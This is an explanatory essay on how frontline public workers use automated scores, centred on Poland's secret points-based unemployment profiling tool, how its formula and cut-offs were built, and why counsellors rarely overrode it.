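# How frontline public workers use automated scores they do not understand, and who is accountable for the result

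## What do street-level workers decide, and what does an automated score change?

Frontline public workers deal with citizens in person and decide how a policy applies to each of them. They include employment counsellors, child-welfare screeners, benefits officers, police officers and teachers. Over the past few decades, many agencies have given these workers an automated score, which is a number, category or recommendation that software computes from information about a person. The worker usually still makes the final decision, often without knowing how the software produced the score. Researchers in public administration, law and computer science study how workers decide with these scores and who is accountable when decisions go wrong.

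A counsellor in an employment office asks a jobseeker about his schooling, past jobs, health and willingness to move or retrain, and ticks one of the answers on her screen for each question. Some replies don't fit any of the answers. A man who would take a job in the next town if there were a bus hasn't said yes or no to commuting, but she still has to tick something. The software then assigns him a category, and the help he can get depends on it. She can accept the category or override it by recording a different one. Polish employment offices worked in roughly this way between 2014 and 2019, with three categories called profiles.

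### What the worker decides

The standard account of frontline work is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980, expanded in 2010), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky. Its title gave researchers the term "street-level bureaucrats" for these workers. Lipsky started from their working conditions. They have more cases than they can treat properly, and new ones keep coming. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) gives the example of a tax office, which would need far more staff to check every return in full. The policies these workers carry out are also vague and have conflicting goals. An employment office, for example, may have to help the people who most need it and also show quick results.

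Workers choose who gets an hour and who gets ten minutes, which rule applies, and how strictly to read it. This room for choice is called discretion. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared it to the hole in a doughnut, with rules, norms and practices as the ring around it. Lipsky thought discretion would always remain, because serving the public takes "human judgment that cannot be programmed and for which machines cannot substitute". Workers also invent shortcuts to get through the day's work, often without their managers' approval. If every counsellor in an office uses the same shortcut on every client, the shortcut becomes the policy for those clients. This is the basis of Lipsky's best-known claim, that public policy is "actually made in the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers".

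Managers find it hard to police what street-level workers decide. Busch (2019), in *Digital Discretion Acceptance and Impact in Street-Level Bureaucracy*, cites an observation by Jeffrey Prottas, Lipsky's research assistant, that a worker has less reason to comply when he knows it is hard to find out what he did. An interview between two people in a small office is a fair example of work that is hard to check.

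How much discretion frontline workers should have is an old dispute. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) traces it to what Lipsky called an essential paradox: workers must treat everyone alike by following the rules and must also respond to each person's circumstances, and more of one means less of the other. Defenders of discretion point out that fixed rules misfire in situations their drafters never imagined. Many people also believe that a decision about someone's life should take that person's circumstances into account. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021), based on an eight-month study of an American child-welfare agency, divides discretion into professional expertise, value judgments and rules of thumb. Value judgments are probably the hardest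 to hand over to an automated score, because past cases can't tell a caseworker how to weigh what a parent wants against what a child needs.

The history of Dutch student grants illustrates the case against discretion. Before computers arrived, officials set each grant largely on their own judgment. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, report that officials might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. The same officials sometimes rang students to ask how they were getting on. Their discretion allowed both kindness and prejudice, and a student could not know which to expect. Fatigue, bad moods and the occasional bribe also affect such decisions, and the officials who make them are unelected.

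Software is one way to reduce inconsistency, but not the only way. Busch recalls Herbert Kaufman's 1960 study of American forest rangers, who often worked alone across the country and still carried out policy in much the same way. Kaufman attributed this mostly to how the organisation had shaped the rangers' values and perceptions, and he thought formal controls would have been less effective without that. Agencies that turn to algorithms hope for a faster method. Green lists their motives as lower costs, more accurate predictions, more consistent decisions, and an "objective" judgment in place of a biased one.

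### From the street to the screen to the system

Bovens and Zouridis used the grants office to describe three stages in how computers changed officials' discretion over several decades. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials handle each case themselves, and computers at most store the data. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through fixed electronic forms, and software does much of the assessment. In a system-level bureaucracy, no official handles a routine case, and the people who design and maintain the system form the core of the organisation.

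The grants office began automating in the mid-1960s, with machines that stored students' details and printed the officers' decisions. Printing required templates, and templates required a fixed set of outcomes. Once the outcomes were fixed, the office knew exactly which facts an assessment required, so it standardised the collection of facts too. By the early 1980s, allocating officers were still formally responsible for the assessment, but they could do little except accept or reject the decision that the computer proposed. A new Student Finance Act removed that step in 1986. Staff then typed in the students' forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected to the result. From about 1996 the typing jobs began to disappear too, because students were submitting their data electronically.

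The officer with the button is the closest precedent for the counsellor with a score, because both are formally responsible for an assessment that someone else's software has already made.

Speeding fines show how automation can remove discretion. A Dutch police officer who stopped a driver could once let him off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine if a road sign had been missing. From 1990, cameras increasingly recorded the number plate and a computer network issued a fixed fine, regardless of whether a sign had been missing.

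Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion in these agencies had moved to designers, legal staff and programmers, whom they call system-level bureaucrats. These staff decide what a vague word in a statute means in code, and their choice then applies to every case. The designers of the grants system, for example, translated the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court rejected. A mistake in the code affects everyone to whom the rule applies, while an officer's mistake affects only the students on his own list.

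Bovens and Zouridis limited their theory to large "decision factories" that apply law with an if/then structure to thousands of similar cases. Dutch child benefit fits this description well. Zouridis and colleagues report that computers made 77% of child benefit decisions in 2014, and that they decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns citizens submit each year. A law that merely lists the interests an official must weigh is much harder to turn into a decision tree. Bovens and Zouridis left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Employment counselling and child protection have much in common with these jobs, which may be why software there so often only advises the worker.

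### Less discretion, or a different kind?

Scholars disagree about how technology affects frontline workers who still handle cases on screen. Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, sorted the literature into two positions. The curtailment thesis is that technology reduces or eliminates frontline discretion. The enablement thesis is that technology also gives workers and citizens new resources for action, such as quicker access to relevant information.

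There is evidence for each. Zouridis and colleagues cite a comparison of employment services in Australia and Denmark, where professionals felt more like administrators after automated classification was introduced. They also cite research on Dutch inspectors, who had less leeway than before but behaved strategically to protect what was left. A 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which they also discuss, concluded that discretion remains at the operational level but computers conceal it from the rest of the organisation. Zouridis and colleagues concede that where the law is complex, workers can still influence the outcome through the information they feed into the system, which matters a great deal for scores.

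Literature reviews have not settled how technology affects street-level workers' discretion. Busch and Helle Zinner Henriksen reviewed 44 articles from 1998 to 2017. They suggest that computerised routines can strengthen ethical and democratic values in public service but weaken professional and relational ones, and they conclude that the territory of the street-level bureaucrat is shrinking. The field has since grown, and Johansson (2025), in *Research on digital discretion*, reviews 168 articles. Yet Northcott (2025), in *Automating street‐level discretion*, still starts from the premise that the extent of technology's influence is unclear. This may be partly because the studies cover different technologies, and a searchable case file need not affect a worker in the same way as a predictive model. The articles that Busch and Henriksen reviewed dealt mostly with databases, case management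 systems and automated systems, whereas artificial intelligence is by far the most common technology in *ICT and discretion*, a review of research from January 2017 to October 2022.

Workers differ over how much discretion they need. Busch surveyed 125 Norwegian public servants, in fields from food safety to customs, and found that professional identity best explained how important they thought discretion was, followed by the complexity of their decisions. The survey measured these attitudes, not how much discretion the workers actually had.

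Much of the dispute over whether automated scores curtail discretion seems easier to resolve if we specify which choice is at issue. A counsellor can have almost no say over the category a score assigns but plenty of say over the answers that produce it. She decides how to ask about commuting and which box to tick for a man who has no bus service. This discretion over inputs can change the result without any override. A researcher who counts overrides may therefore report that the score curtails her discretion, while one who sits in on the interviews may get the opposite impression.

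### Kinds of score

Under full automation, no person takes part in the individual decision. Decision support keeps a person involved, to varying degrees. Thomas Sheridan's 1992 scale of automation has ten points between the extremes. Busch uses three labels. In an "infocracy", software supplies information and perhaps some options, and the worker decides. In a "canocracy", the computer analyses the options and carries out a decision, which a worker may overrule. In a "robocracy", no worker is involved. The case of the counsellor and her category is closest to a canocracy.

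How the software computes the score is a separate matter. The simplest method is a points-based formula, which adds up numbers that somebody attached to the answers beforehand:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x stands for an answer, such as 1 if the jobseeker has been out of work for over a year and 0 if he has not. Each w is the number of points for that answer. Thresholds divide the totals into categories. Suppose an agency gives 3 points for being out of work for over a year, 2 for lack of vocational training and 1 for living far from a town, and puts everyone with 5 or more into the group with the greatest need. A jobseeker who lives in a town, has been out of work for two years and has no training scores 5, which puts him in that group. If the counsellor decides that a half-finished course counts as training, the jobseeker's score falls to 3 and he is no longer in the group.

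A statistical model can have the same form, but analysts estimate the weights by finding the values that best fit records of what happened to earlier jobseekers. In logistic regression, a common version, they use the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) to turn the summed score into a probability, such as that of still being unemployed in a year. With machine learning, the computer derives far more of the rule from the data, including combinations of answers that no analyst thought to try, and the model may have a vast number of parameters.

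These methods fail in different ways. Anyone with the table can recompute a points score by hand, but the points may be based only on someone's opinion. An agency can check the predictions of a statistical or machine-learned model against what later happened, but the model inherits the faults of the records behind it. Saxena and colleagues warn that such administrative data are often biased and poorly collected. With the most complex models, even the developers may be unable to trace why a particular person got a particular score.

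### Why the worker may not understand it

A score is opaque to a worker when she cannot tell how the inputs lead to it. The formula may be secret, either because the agency fears that clients or staff would learn which answers produce the score they want, or because a vendor treats it as a trade secret. She may have access to the formula but no training in how to read it. Or the model may be too complex for her to follow even with a reasonable amount of training.

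Secrecy and lack of training are separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the other. Publishing a formula ends the secrecy, but a counsellor who has never learned what a weight is still won't understand it. Training does little if the trainers are not allowed to disclose the formula.

Software can be complex without machine learning. Zouridis and colleagues describe the systems behind Dutch child benefit and income assessment, which perform calculations that no one would call artificial intelligence. But staff had added to these systems for so many years that even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from the rest of the administrative process. Simple tools can be opaque too, since a counsellor cannot check a score against a six-line points table they are not allowed to see.

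### Reliance, oversight and accountability

A worker may be right to follow a score she does not understand, since it may be more accurate than she is. Automation bias means relying on an automated recommendation more than its reliability warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. To show that workers have this bias, researchers need to know how often the recommendations were right and what the workers would have decided without them, not just how often the workers agreed with the software.

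Many policies rely on workers to catch the software's mistakes. Human oversight is the requirement that a person be able to understand, check and overrule an automated output. Green uses the term for judgment made when an algorithm produces a specific prediction, as when a judge decides whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant before trial. Institutional oversight covers the whole system. In Green's version, an agency must justify adopting an algorithm in writing, and the justification must pass public review before the agency may use the algorithm.

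Bovens elsewhere defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what he did, the forum can question him and pass judgment, and he may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. Giving reasons is therefore not enough for accountability if nobody can question them.

Accountability was easy to trace in the old grants office. The officer decided, and a line chief who had to sign the decision could ask him why. An automated system replaced him, and Bovens and Zouridis ask who its designers answer to for the way they turned a statute into decision trees. A counsellor who uses a score is still accountable in the older way, because she signs the decision and her supervisor or the jobseeker can ask her for the reasons. She can account for the questions she asked and the answers she ticked, but if she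 does not understand the formula, she cannot explain why those answers put the jobseeker in one category and not another.

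## How was the Polish unemployment score calculated, and what were counsellors told?

Poland's profiling score came from a points-based formula. The Ministry of Labour and Social Policy kept the table of points secret until it lost a court case in 2016, so for almost two years hardly anyone outside the ministry could recompute a jobseeker's score.

The ministry began work on the tool in June 2012. Registered unemployment reached 13.4% that year, and more than two million people were out of work. Employment offices had so little to offer that in 2011 fewer than 13% of registered people got training, subsidised work or similar help. The law gave priority to groups in a difficult position, such as single parents and the long-term unemployed, but about 90% of the unemployed belonged to one of these groups, so office staff still had to choose whom to help. The ministry could not make that choice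 for them, because the offices had belonged to local government since 2000, but it could propose laws and supply the offices with software.

Anyone who registered as unemployed got free public health insurance, but only about 17% received unemployment benefit. Offices complained that many registered people wanted the insurance and had no interest in a job. The ministry tried to separate insurance from registration, but the Ministry of Finance did not agree. The score's designers then gave penalty points to people who said they had registered for the insurance.

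### What each profile opened and closed

From 2014, every unemployed person had to go through profiling, and anyone who refused lost their unemployed status. The software recommended one of three profiles.

Profile I was for people the ministry considered most employable. They were mostly limited to job placement, although an office could offer them training or a grant to start a business if it considered the case "justified".

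Profile II was for the middle group and offered the widest range of help: placement, careers advice, training, apprenticeships, subsidised jobs and business grants, as far as the office had money for them. It also imposed the strictest duties, and anyone who refused to cooperate could be removed from the register and lose every entitlement.

Profile III was for people with the lowest supposed employability, and it excluded them from all the regular programmes. The law allowed offices to send them to outside contractors or to two kinds of optional programme, but few offices ran either. Jędrzej Niklas, a legal scholar who studied the system from its early days, writes in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* that they were "written off as a helpless group". The sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, estimate that this may have affected 300,000 to 400,000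 people a year. Poland's Supreme Audit Office concluded in 2019 that the lack of support had helped to keep them unemployed.

The one advantage of Profile III was that people in it kept their health insurance without having to look for work. This might have suited someone who had registered only for the insurance, but it didn't help someone who wanted a welding course and had lost the chance to take one.

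### From answers to a score

The formula used the answers to 24 questions. The software filled in eight of them from the office's records: age, sex, education, work experience, foreign languages, disability, time out of work, and any refusals of help or missed appointments. The counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview, choosing from fixed lists of answers, and could not leave a question blank.

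Each answer, or sometimes a combination of answers, was worth between 0 and 8 points. More points meant lower employability, so the best score was 0. The software gave every woman 1 point for her sex, so only men could score 0.

The software then sorted the points into two sums. "Distance from the labour market" covered obstacles such as poor qualifications, ill health or a long journey to work. "Readiness to enter or return to the labour market" covered motivation and attitude. The second name is confusing, since a high sum on the readiness scale meant that the person was less ready. The software multiplied the sums by coefficients and combined them in a linear formula, which has this general form:

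score = a × D + b × R

D is the sum for distance, R is the sum for readiness, and a and b are the coefficients. The software then compared the result with two fixed cut-offs. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, a total of more than 22 points out of a possible 155 put a person in profile II, and more than 59 put them in profile III. A counsellor who overrode the recommended profile had to justify the change in writing.

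### A worked score

The example in this table is a healthy man of 52 who left school early, speaks no foreign language, has been out of work for over two years and lives in a remote village. The points are real, but the example treats both coefficients as 1 and assumes that his answers to the remaining questions add no points.

| Question | Answer recorded | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
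| Sex | Male | 0 | 0 |
| Age | 50 or over | 5 | 5 |
| Education | Lower-secondary or below | 8 | 13 |
| Foreign languages | None | 7 | 20 |
| Disability | None | 0 | 20 |
| Time out of work | 24 months or longer | 6 | 26 |
| Place of residence | Village far from the labour market | 5 | 31 |
| Main reason for registering | Health insurance | 4 | 35 |
| Would register if already insured | No | 4 | 39 |
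| Expects to find work alone | No, the office should find it | 7 | 46 |
| Prepared a job application last month | No | 4 | 50 |
| Minimum-wage job or no job | The job, on certain conditions | 1 | 51 |
| Reason to work apart from the income | None | 2 | 53 |
| When available to start | Unable to tell | 8 | 61 |

With 61 points he is in profile III. His records alone give him 26, which ruled out profile I before the counsellor asked him anything. His interview answers determine which of the other two profiles he gets. If he had said that he could start work immediately, he would have scored 53 and been placed in profile II, which offers training courses and subsidised jobs. A man who must first find somebody to look after his mother might honestly say that he doesn't know when he could start, and the extra 8 points would exclude him from those courses and jobs. He would also have been in profile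 II, with 57 points, if he had said that he registered mainly to get help finding a job.

Attitude alone could also put someone in profile III. The worst answers to nine of the interview questions add up to 62 points, so on the same assumptions, a healthy graduate in a large city who gave all nine would be in that profile.

### Where the points came from

Most countries that use statistical profiling for jobseekers have a model that predicts long-term unemployment, and analysts can check those predictions against what later happened. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) reconstructed the Polish method from the ministry's internal reports and found that it did not predict long-term unemployment.

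A team of ministry officials and staff from eight employment offices drew up the questions, the answers and the first set of points. Participants later described the process to researchers as "brainstorming", "disputes" and "discussions". The team relied mostly on their own experience and only loosely on research about profiling. A statistician joined after the team had made the main choices, to improve the questionnaire and adjust the formula.

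Part of that adjustment consisted of changing the points to raise a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. Psychologists use it to check whether the questions in a test hang together:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the individual questions / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of questions. If people who score high on one question tend to score high on the others, the total varies far more than it would if the answers were unrelated, and alpha is closer to 1. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should exceed 0.7, though the Polish designers accepted 0.6. Because alpha depends partly on the points given for each answer, a designer can raise it by changing the points, even if no jobseeker's answers change. For the readiness scale, alpha rose from 0.395 in the pilot to above 0.7 in 2014. The distance scale still had not reached 0.6 by December 2014, although a simulation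 suggested that further changes to the points would bring it to 0.661. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues call adjusting the points in this way "torturing" the data. The ministry cited satisfactory alpha results as confirmation that the tool was reliable.

Alpha does not measure whether people with high scores take longer to find work, and some of the points look odd as predictors of that. A person who spoke no foreign language got 7 points, while a person unemployed for one to two years got 2, even though long unemployment is well known to make finding work harder. Language skills tend to go with education, so giving 7 points for lacking them may have made the scale more consistent, whether or not local employers cared about languages.

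The model was also unsuited to the task in a more basic way. Psychometric models of this kind are meant to measure hidden traits, such as mathematical ability, that cause a person's answers in a test. Applied to the distance scale, the model implies that a hidden "distance" causes a jobseeker's age, education and address. Psychometricians also expect each measurement to contain some error, but the Polish software made no allowance for it and put jobseekers with 59 and 60 points in different categories.

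The score may still have been useful. Age, poor education, disability and a remote address are plausible obstacles to finding work, and people in profile III may well have had worse prospects on average. But the ministry never tested whether they did. It saw signs that the tool worked in the lack of mass protest from office staff and in how rarely they overrode results, fewer than 1 in 100 in the early months. Neither the counsellors nor the ministry had an error rate to help them judge how far to trust the score.

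### Tuning the formula to fixed shares

Unlike the points, the cut-offs came from a split the ministry had chosen before the analysis began: 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. The statistician tried variants of the formula on the pilot data until the results came close to that split.

The ministry cited a test sample of 6,605 unemployed people. An analyst can split them 20–60–20 by ranking them by score and drawing one line above the lowest 1,321 and another below the highest 1,321, which leaves 3,963 in between. This method produces the same split whatever the scores measure. If everyone in the sample had scored 10 points lower, meaning they were more employable, both lines would have moved down by 10 points and the same people would have been in profile III.

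The Act on employment promotion, as quoted by the Polish Constitutional Tribunal, defined a profile as the range of help appropriate to the unemployed person's needs. The ministry, however, did not use statistics to find out how many people were in a difficult position or to form groups with similar problems, though its handbook promised "homogeneous" groups. In an internal report, it justified the split with "practical, economic and strategic considerations". The most obvious of these was money, since the new formula would reduce the share of unemployed people in a priority group from about 90% to about 60%.

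In 2015 the ministry changed the target to 15–70–15 and adjusted the formula again, without telling parliament or the public. The ministry estimated that the change would affect the classification of more than 10% of the unemployed, "a group of hundreds of thousands of people".

Neither target was met. The last column gives the shares Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article for HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute.

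| Profile | First target | Later target | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20% | 15% | 2% |
| II | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| III | 20% | 15% | 33% |

Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues cite similar year-end figures for 2015 to 2019, with about 2% in profile I, 63 to 68% in profile II and 29 to 35% in profile III. Profile II was near its planned size, but profile III was about twice as large as the ministry intended and profile I was almost empty.

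Fixed cut-offs produce the planned split only if new jobseekers' recorded answers resemble those in the data used for tuning, and evidently they did not. The reason is less clear. Year-end figures count only people who are still registered, so they leave out those who found a job quickly, which would shrink profile I. Counsellors may also have recorded answers differently once the profiles had consequences. The ministry left the system in place with about a third of the unemployed in a category it had designed for 15%.

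### The formula came before the law

In Poland the questionnaire largely came before the law, whereas Bovens and Zouridis described designers who turn an existing statute into decision trees. The team had a first version of the questionnaire, complete with points, on 31 January 2013. Twenty-four offices tested a later version between July and September, and the team settled the final one in December. The government published its draft of the Act on 31 July 2013. It published the draft regulation, which listed the factors to consider, on 30 December, about three weeks after the questionnaire was finished. Parliament passed the Act in March 2014, and the minister issued the regulation in May. One participant told researchers that the outlines of the law were "top secret", so the team worked "a bit in the dark".

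The regulation named 15 factors, such as a person's reasons for registering and readiness to adapt to the labour market. It did not specify how much each factor should count or set boundaries between the profiles, so an office could have read it as an instruction to weigh up each case. The formula replaced that judgment with fixed points. The counsellor also had to tick one main reason for registering, although the regulation referred to "reasons" in the plural.

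One question asked what the jobseeker was able to do to improve his chances of finding work. The designers treated every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" as a good sign. Those answers included working without a contract, which the Polish Labour Code forbids, and commuting for more than an hour and a half each way, although the law did not oblige anyone to accept a job that far from home. A jobseeker who insisted on his legal rights could therefore look less willing than one who waived them.

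Internal documents and interviews with twelve people who worked on the tool or the law suggest that the management of the ministry and its labour market department mainly made these choices. The invited office staff had less say, and the statistician worked within limits that others had set. Bovens and Zouridis would instead attribute the choices to system-level bureaucrats. The difference matters for accountability because a minister, unlike a programmer, answers to parliament, at least if parliament knows that a decision was made.

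The participants also had their own reasons to prefer a formula to a law. The ministry wanted the local offices to apply the same criteria but had no formal power to make them. The office staff on the team wanted fewer people to be entitled to scarce help. Several participants saw the formula as a way around rules on health insurance and assistance that they considered bad but could not get changed. One of them said that the unemployed often exploited the duty to help them, and that the tool was meant "to improve a little bit" something that had worked badly from the start. One can sympathise with the overloaded offices, but the jobseekers who lost access to training had no chance to argue their case.

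### What the ministry told counsellors

In 2014 the ministry gave counsellors a handbook with step-by-step instructions and an explanation of why profiling was necessary. In it, the ministry presented the tool as a remedy for "subjective" judgment by office staff and described the people whom the questionnaire would place in profile III as "barely or not at all interested" in help with returning to work. That description is about motivation, but the man in the worked example got half of his 61 points for his age, schooling, languages, address and time out of work.

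The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and the list of answers from the jobseeker. Counsellors were to ask each question as if it were open-ended, then tick the option that matched the reply. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry justified this as a way to prevent abuse, since jobseekers who saw the options might give false answers to get services they were not entitled to. But jobseekers who could not see the options were also unlikely to think of them all. The question about improving one's chances had more than ten possible answers, and a jobseeker might mention only one or two.

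Under the handbook, a counsellor could change the profile if she sensed a discrepancy between the jobseeker's attitude and his answers. She was therefore checking the jobseeker's honesty more than the quality of the formula. If she went to change a profile, the software displayed a warning in green that it recorded all such changes.

The ministry does not seem to have told counsellors how many points an answer carried. When an online newspaper, *Dziennik Internautów*, published leaked copies of the questionnaire and the handbook in 2014, the scoring rules stayed secret, which suggests that the staff materials did not contain them. Counsellors who read the handbook carefully could still work out which answers the ministry approved of. The handbook explained, for instance, that the right motive for registering was to get help in finding a job. But they could not work out that registering for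 health insurance carried a penalty of 4 points and registering for a pre-retirement benefit a penalty of 8, or how close the person they were interviewing was to a cut-off. They also had no uniform guidance on what to do when a reply fitted none of the options, and no way of knowing that the ministry had chosen the size of each profile in advance.

Jobseekers knew even less than counsellors. One jobseeker, who had never heard that there were three profiles, told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that the counsellor had simply started asking questions. The law gave jobseekers no right to an explanation of the result and no procedure for appealing it.

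*Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, an early critique of these arrangements, was written by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz for the Polish digital rights organisation Fundacja Panoptykon. The October 2015 report used statistics from 100 employment offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. Fundacja Panoptykon (2016) summarises its main objections as a lack of transparency and criteria that led to discrimination. The report recommended public criteria set out in law and a right of appeal.

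### The secrecy and the court ruling

In the summer of 2015 the foundation used Poland's rules on access to public information to request the algorithm from the ministry. The ministry refused, arguing that disclosure would harm the quality of the measurement and invite abuse. The foundation sued, and on 5 April 2016 the Provincial Administrative Court in Warsaw ruled that the formula was public information because it affected how the state distributed public services. The foundation then published the scoring rules.

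The ministry's fear of abuse had some basis. AlgorithmWatch reports that publication helped unemployed people to understand the system and, in some cases, to game it. Sixteen of the 24 answers came from an interview, and a jobseeker who knew that "immediately" scored 0 had an incentive to say it. But the risk came largely from the design, in which a few unverifiable statements about attitude could decide what help a person got. Secrecy made those questions harder to game, and it also kept honest jobseekers from knowing that a casual remark about insurance had counted against them.

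It also kept the formula from people who could have found its faults. As late as 2020, the researchers Kuziemski and Misuraca mistook the formula for a form of artificial intelligence. Even after the points table became public, it could only show a counsellor how the software had added up the answers. The explanation for the cut-offs was in the ministry's internal statistical reports, which researchers obtained after the ruling.

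## Why did counsellors so rarely overrule the score?

Polish counsellors could reject any profile the software recommended, but they almost never did. In 2015 the ministry told employment office directors that counsellors had altered the profile in 0.58% of cases. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, who cite the ministry's letter, add that 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once.

About half the counsellors had overridden the software, but hardly any profiles changed, probably because each of them had done so only a few times. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. If every counsellor profiled that many, an override rate of 0.58% comes to between one and two overrides per counsellor, or about three for each counsellor who made any.

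The rate may have risen later. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) puts corrections at below 4%. The difference is probably due to the period covered, since the ministry's letter can cover little more than the first year of profiling, while the 2022 study also draws on ministry evaluations that run to the third quarter of 2016. The workload was heaviest at the start, when offices had to profile everyone already on the register as well as new arrivals. In 2016 the ministry issued a second version of its handbook and lost the court case over the formula. The lighter workload, the new handbook and the court ruling could each have made counsellors more willing to override the score, and it is hard to tell which of them did. The 4% figure is only an upper limit, and even at that rate counsellors would have accepted 24 out of every 25 recommendations.

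The ministry counted the rarity of overrides as a sign that the tool worked. But a low rate can come about in several ways. If counsellors only override results that really are wrong, then

override rate = w × n × c

where w is the share of results that are wrong, n is the share of those errors that counsellors notice, and c is the share of the noticed errors that they go on to correct. If 0.6% of profiles were wrong and counsellors noticed and corrected nearly all of them, the rate would be about 0.58%. It would also be about 0.58% if 10% of profiles were wrong, counsellors noticed half of these, and they corrected one in nine of the errors they noticed.

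Nobody at the ministry had measured w, but there is some reason to think it was not tiny. The Supreme Audit Office inspected employment offices and found that in most of them, jobseekers had trouble understanding some of the questions, and it was unclear how to interpret some of the suggested answers (Flaszyńska, 2020, *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*). The auditors concluded that this could lead to the wrong profile. The counsellors' working conditions suggest that n and c were low.

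### Fifteen seconds a question

Counsellors had very little time to notice an error. According to the ministry's statistics, the average profiling interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions the counsellor had to answer on screen. In 2015, 69% of interviews took at most 4 minutes, or 15 seconds a question, which is not long enough to find out why a man can't say when he could start work. These times come from the electronic system, so they may leave out any conversation before the counsellor opened the questionnaire.

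The pressure was greatest in the first months. In one short-staffed office that researchers studied soon after profiling began, an interview took about 7 minutes and staff saw 60 to 70 people a day, which adds up to seven or eight hours of interviews.

Many interviews also took place in open-plan or shared offices, although the law required confidentiality. A jobseeker may not want to mention depression or a drinking problem with a stranger at the next desk. If he keeps quiet, the counsellor has no reason to doubt the score.

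The reform gave the offices this new duty but no more staff. According to the OECD's *Capacity assessment of the public employment services*, local administrations still rarely pay for extra staff, especially in poorer regions.

The shortage of time affects both n and c, because a counsellor who rushes through the questions will miss errors and be reluctant to spend time on the ones she sees. So longer interviews alone might not have raised the override rate much if counsellors still had other reasons not to override.

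### What an override cost, and what it could achieve

A counsellor could accept a profile without explanation but had to type a justification to change it. If that took two minutes, it would have made a five-minute interview 40% longer.

A counsellor who changed a profile had to ignore a green warning that the software registered every change. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff didn't override the score mainly because they lacked time, but they also feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. In 2014 the ministry produced an internal report on the reasons for changes of profile, so somebody there had presumably read the counsellors' explanations. The ministry may only have wanted to improve the tool, but a counsellor could not know who would read her justification or whether they would hold it against her.

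A counsellor risked much less by accepting a wrong profile than by overruling it. Nobody asked her for reasons, and the jobseeker could not appeal. If a manager objected, she could answer that the profile came from the ministry's own tool. The mistake mostly harmed the jobseeker. The office's action plan for a person in profile III could last up to 720 days, so an uncorrected error might affect him for almost two years.

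The secrecy of the formula made it harder to write a convincing justification. A counsellor might feel that profile III was wrong for a man who had to arrange care for his mother before he could work. But she could not point out that a single answer had pushed him over the cut-off, because she had not seen the points given for each answer. She could offer only her impression of him, and the ministry had introduced profiling because it distrusted such impressions.

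An override could also create more work for the counsellor. In one office, counsellors saw people in profile II up to once a week and people in profile III as little as twice a year, so moving someone from III to II could turn two meetings a year into about fifty. A counsellor there told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that profile III was "a big plus" for her because she did not have to look after the people in it, which left more time for those she could help.

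Staff in the same office believed that most people in profile III had registered only for the health insurance. This belief had some basis, since Flaszyńska reports that 41% of everyone who registered in the first half of 2019 gave insurance as their main reason. But someone who needs insurance may also want a job, and counsellors who assumed otherwise had little reason to question that person's profile.

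Some jobseekers aimed for profile III. According to Flaszyńska, the questionnaire eventually began to circulate on the internet, and people who wanted the office to lose interest in them prepared their answers accordingly. The handbook allowed counsellors to change the profile when a person's attitude did not match his answers, which covered this situation. But a counsellor who used the rule would have had to see an unwilling client far more often.

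The bonus system rewarded similar choices. Offices that got more people into work received extra money, which they could pay out to staff. Flaszyńska writes that employees, whose wages were low, often thought of it as a fourteenth month's salary. One senior manager told researchers that staff should "pick raisins", meaning they should spend the budget on people certain to complete a course or internship. The manager had in mind motivated people from profile I, for whom the law already allowed exceptions, so no override was necessary. Moving people up from profile III would have given the office more candidates who were hard to place.

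Moving from profile III to profile II formally made a jobseeker eligible for every regular programme, but the offices had little to give. Flaszyńska's figures for the whole period show that vocational training made up only 0.5% of the help that people in profile II received. Internships made up 9.9%, compared with 0.8% in profile III, and referrals to jobs made up 43.8%. A counsellor who went to the trouble of overriding the score for a man who wanted a welding course would probably not have got him the course, though his chances of an internship would have improved.

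But workload cannot explain everything. If counsellors had mainly wanted to save time, they would often have overridden the software to move difficult people from profile II down to profile III. At least one counsellor did something like this, making sure homeless people ended up in profile III whatever their score. If this had been common, though, the override rate would have been much higher. Either the justification and the warning discouraged these changes as well, or counsellors got the profile they wanted through the answers they entered, which the ministry did not count as overrides.

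### Staff who disliked profiling and went along with it

The counsellors' acceptance of the results did not mean that the offices liked the system. Between 21 March and 11 April 2016, the ministry surveyed the employment offices about profiling, and 327 of the roughly 340 offices replied. Flaszyńska gives these results:

| Opinion | Share of offices |
|---|---|
| Profiling does not help us direct assistance better | 44.6% |
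| Hard to say whether it helps | 21.4% |
| The rules on profiling need to change | 80.1% |
| The list of help allowed in each profile is unsuitable | 87.8% |
| The system is not flexible enough | 54.1% |

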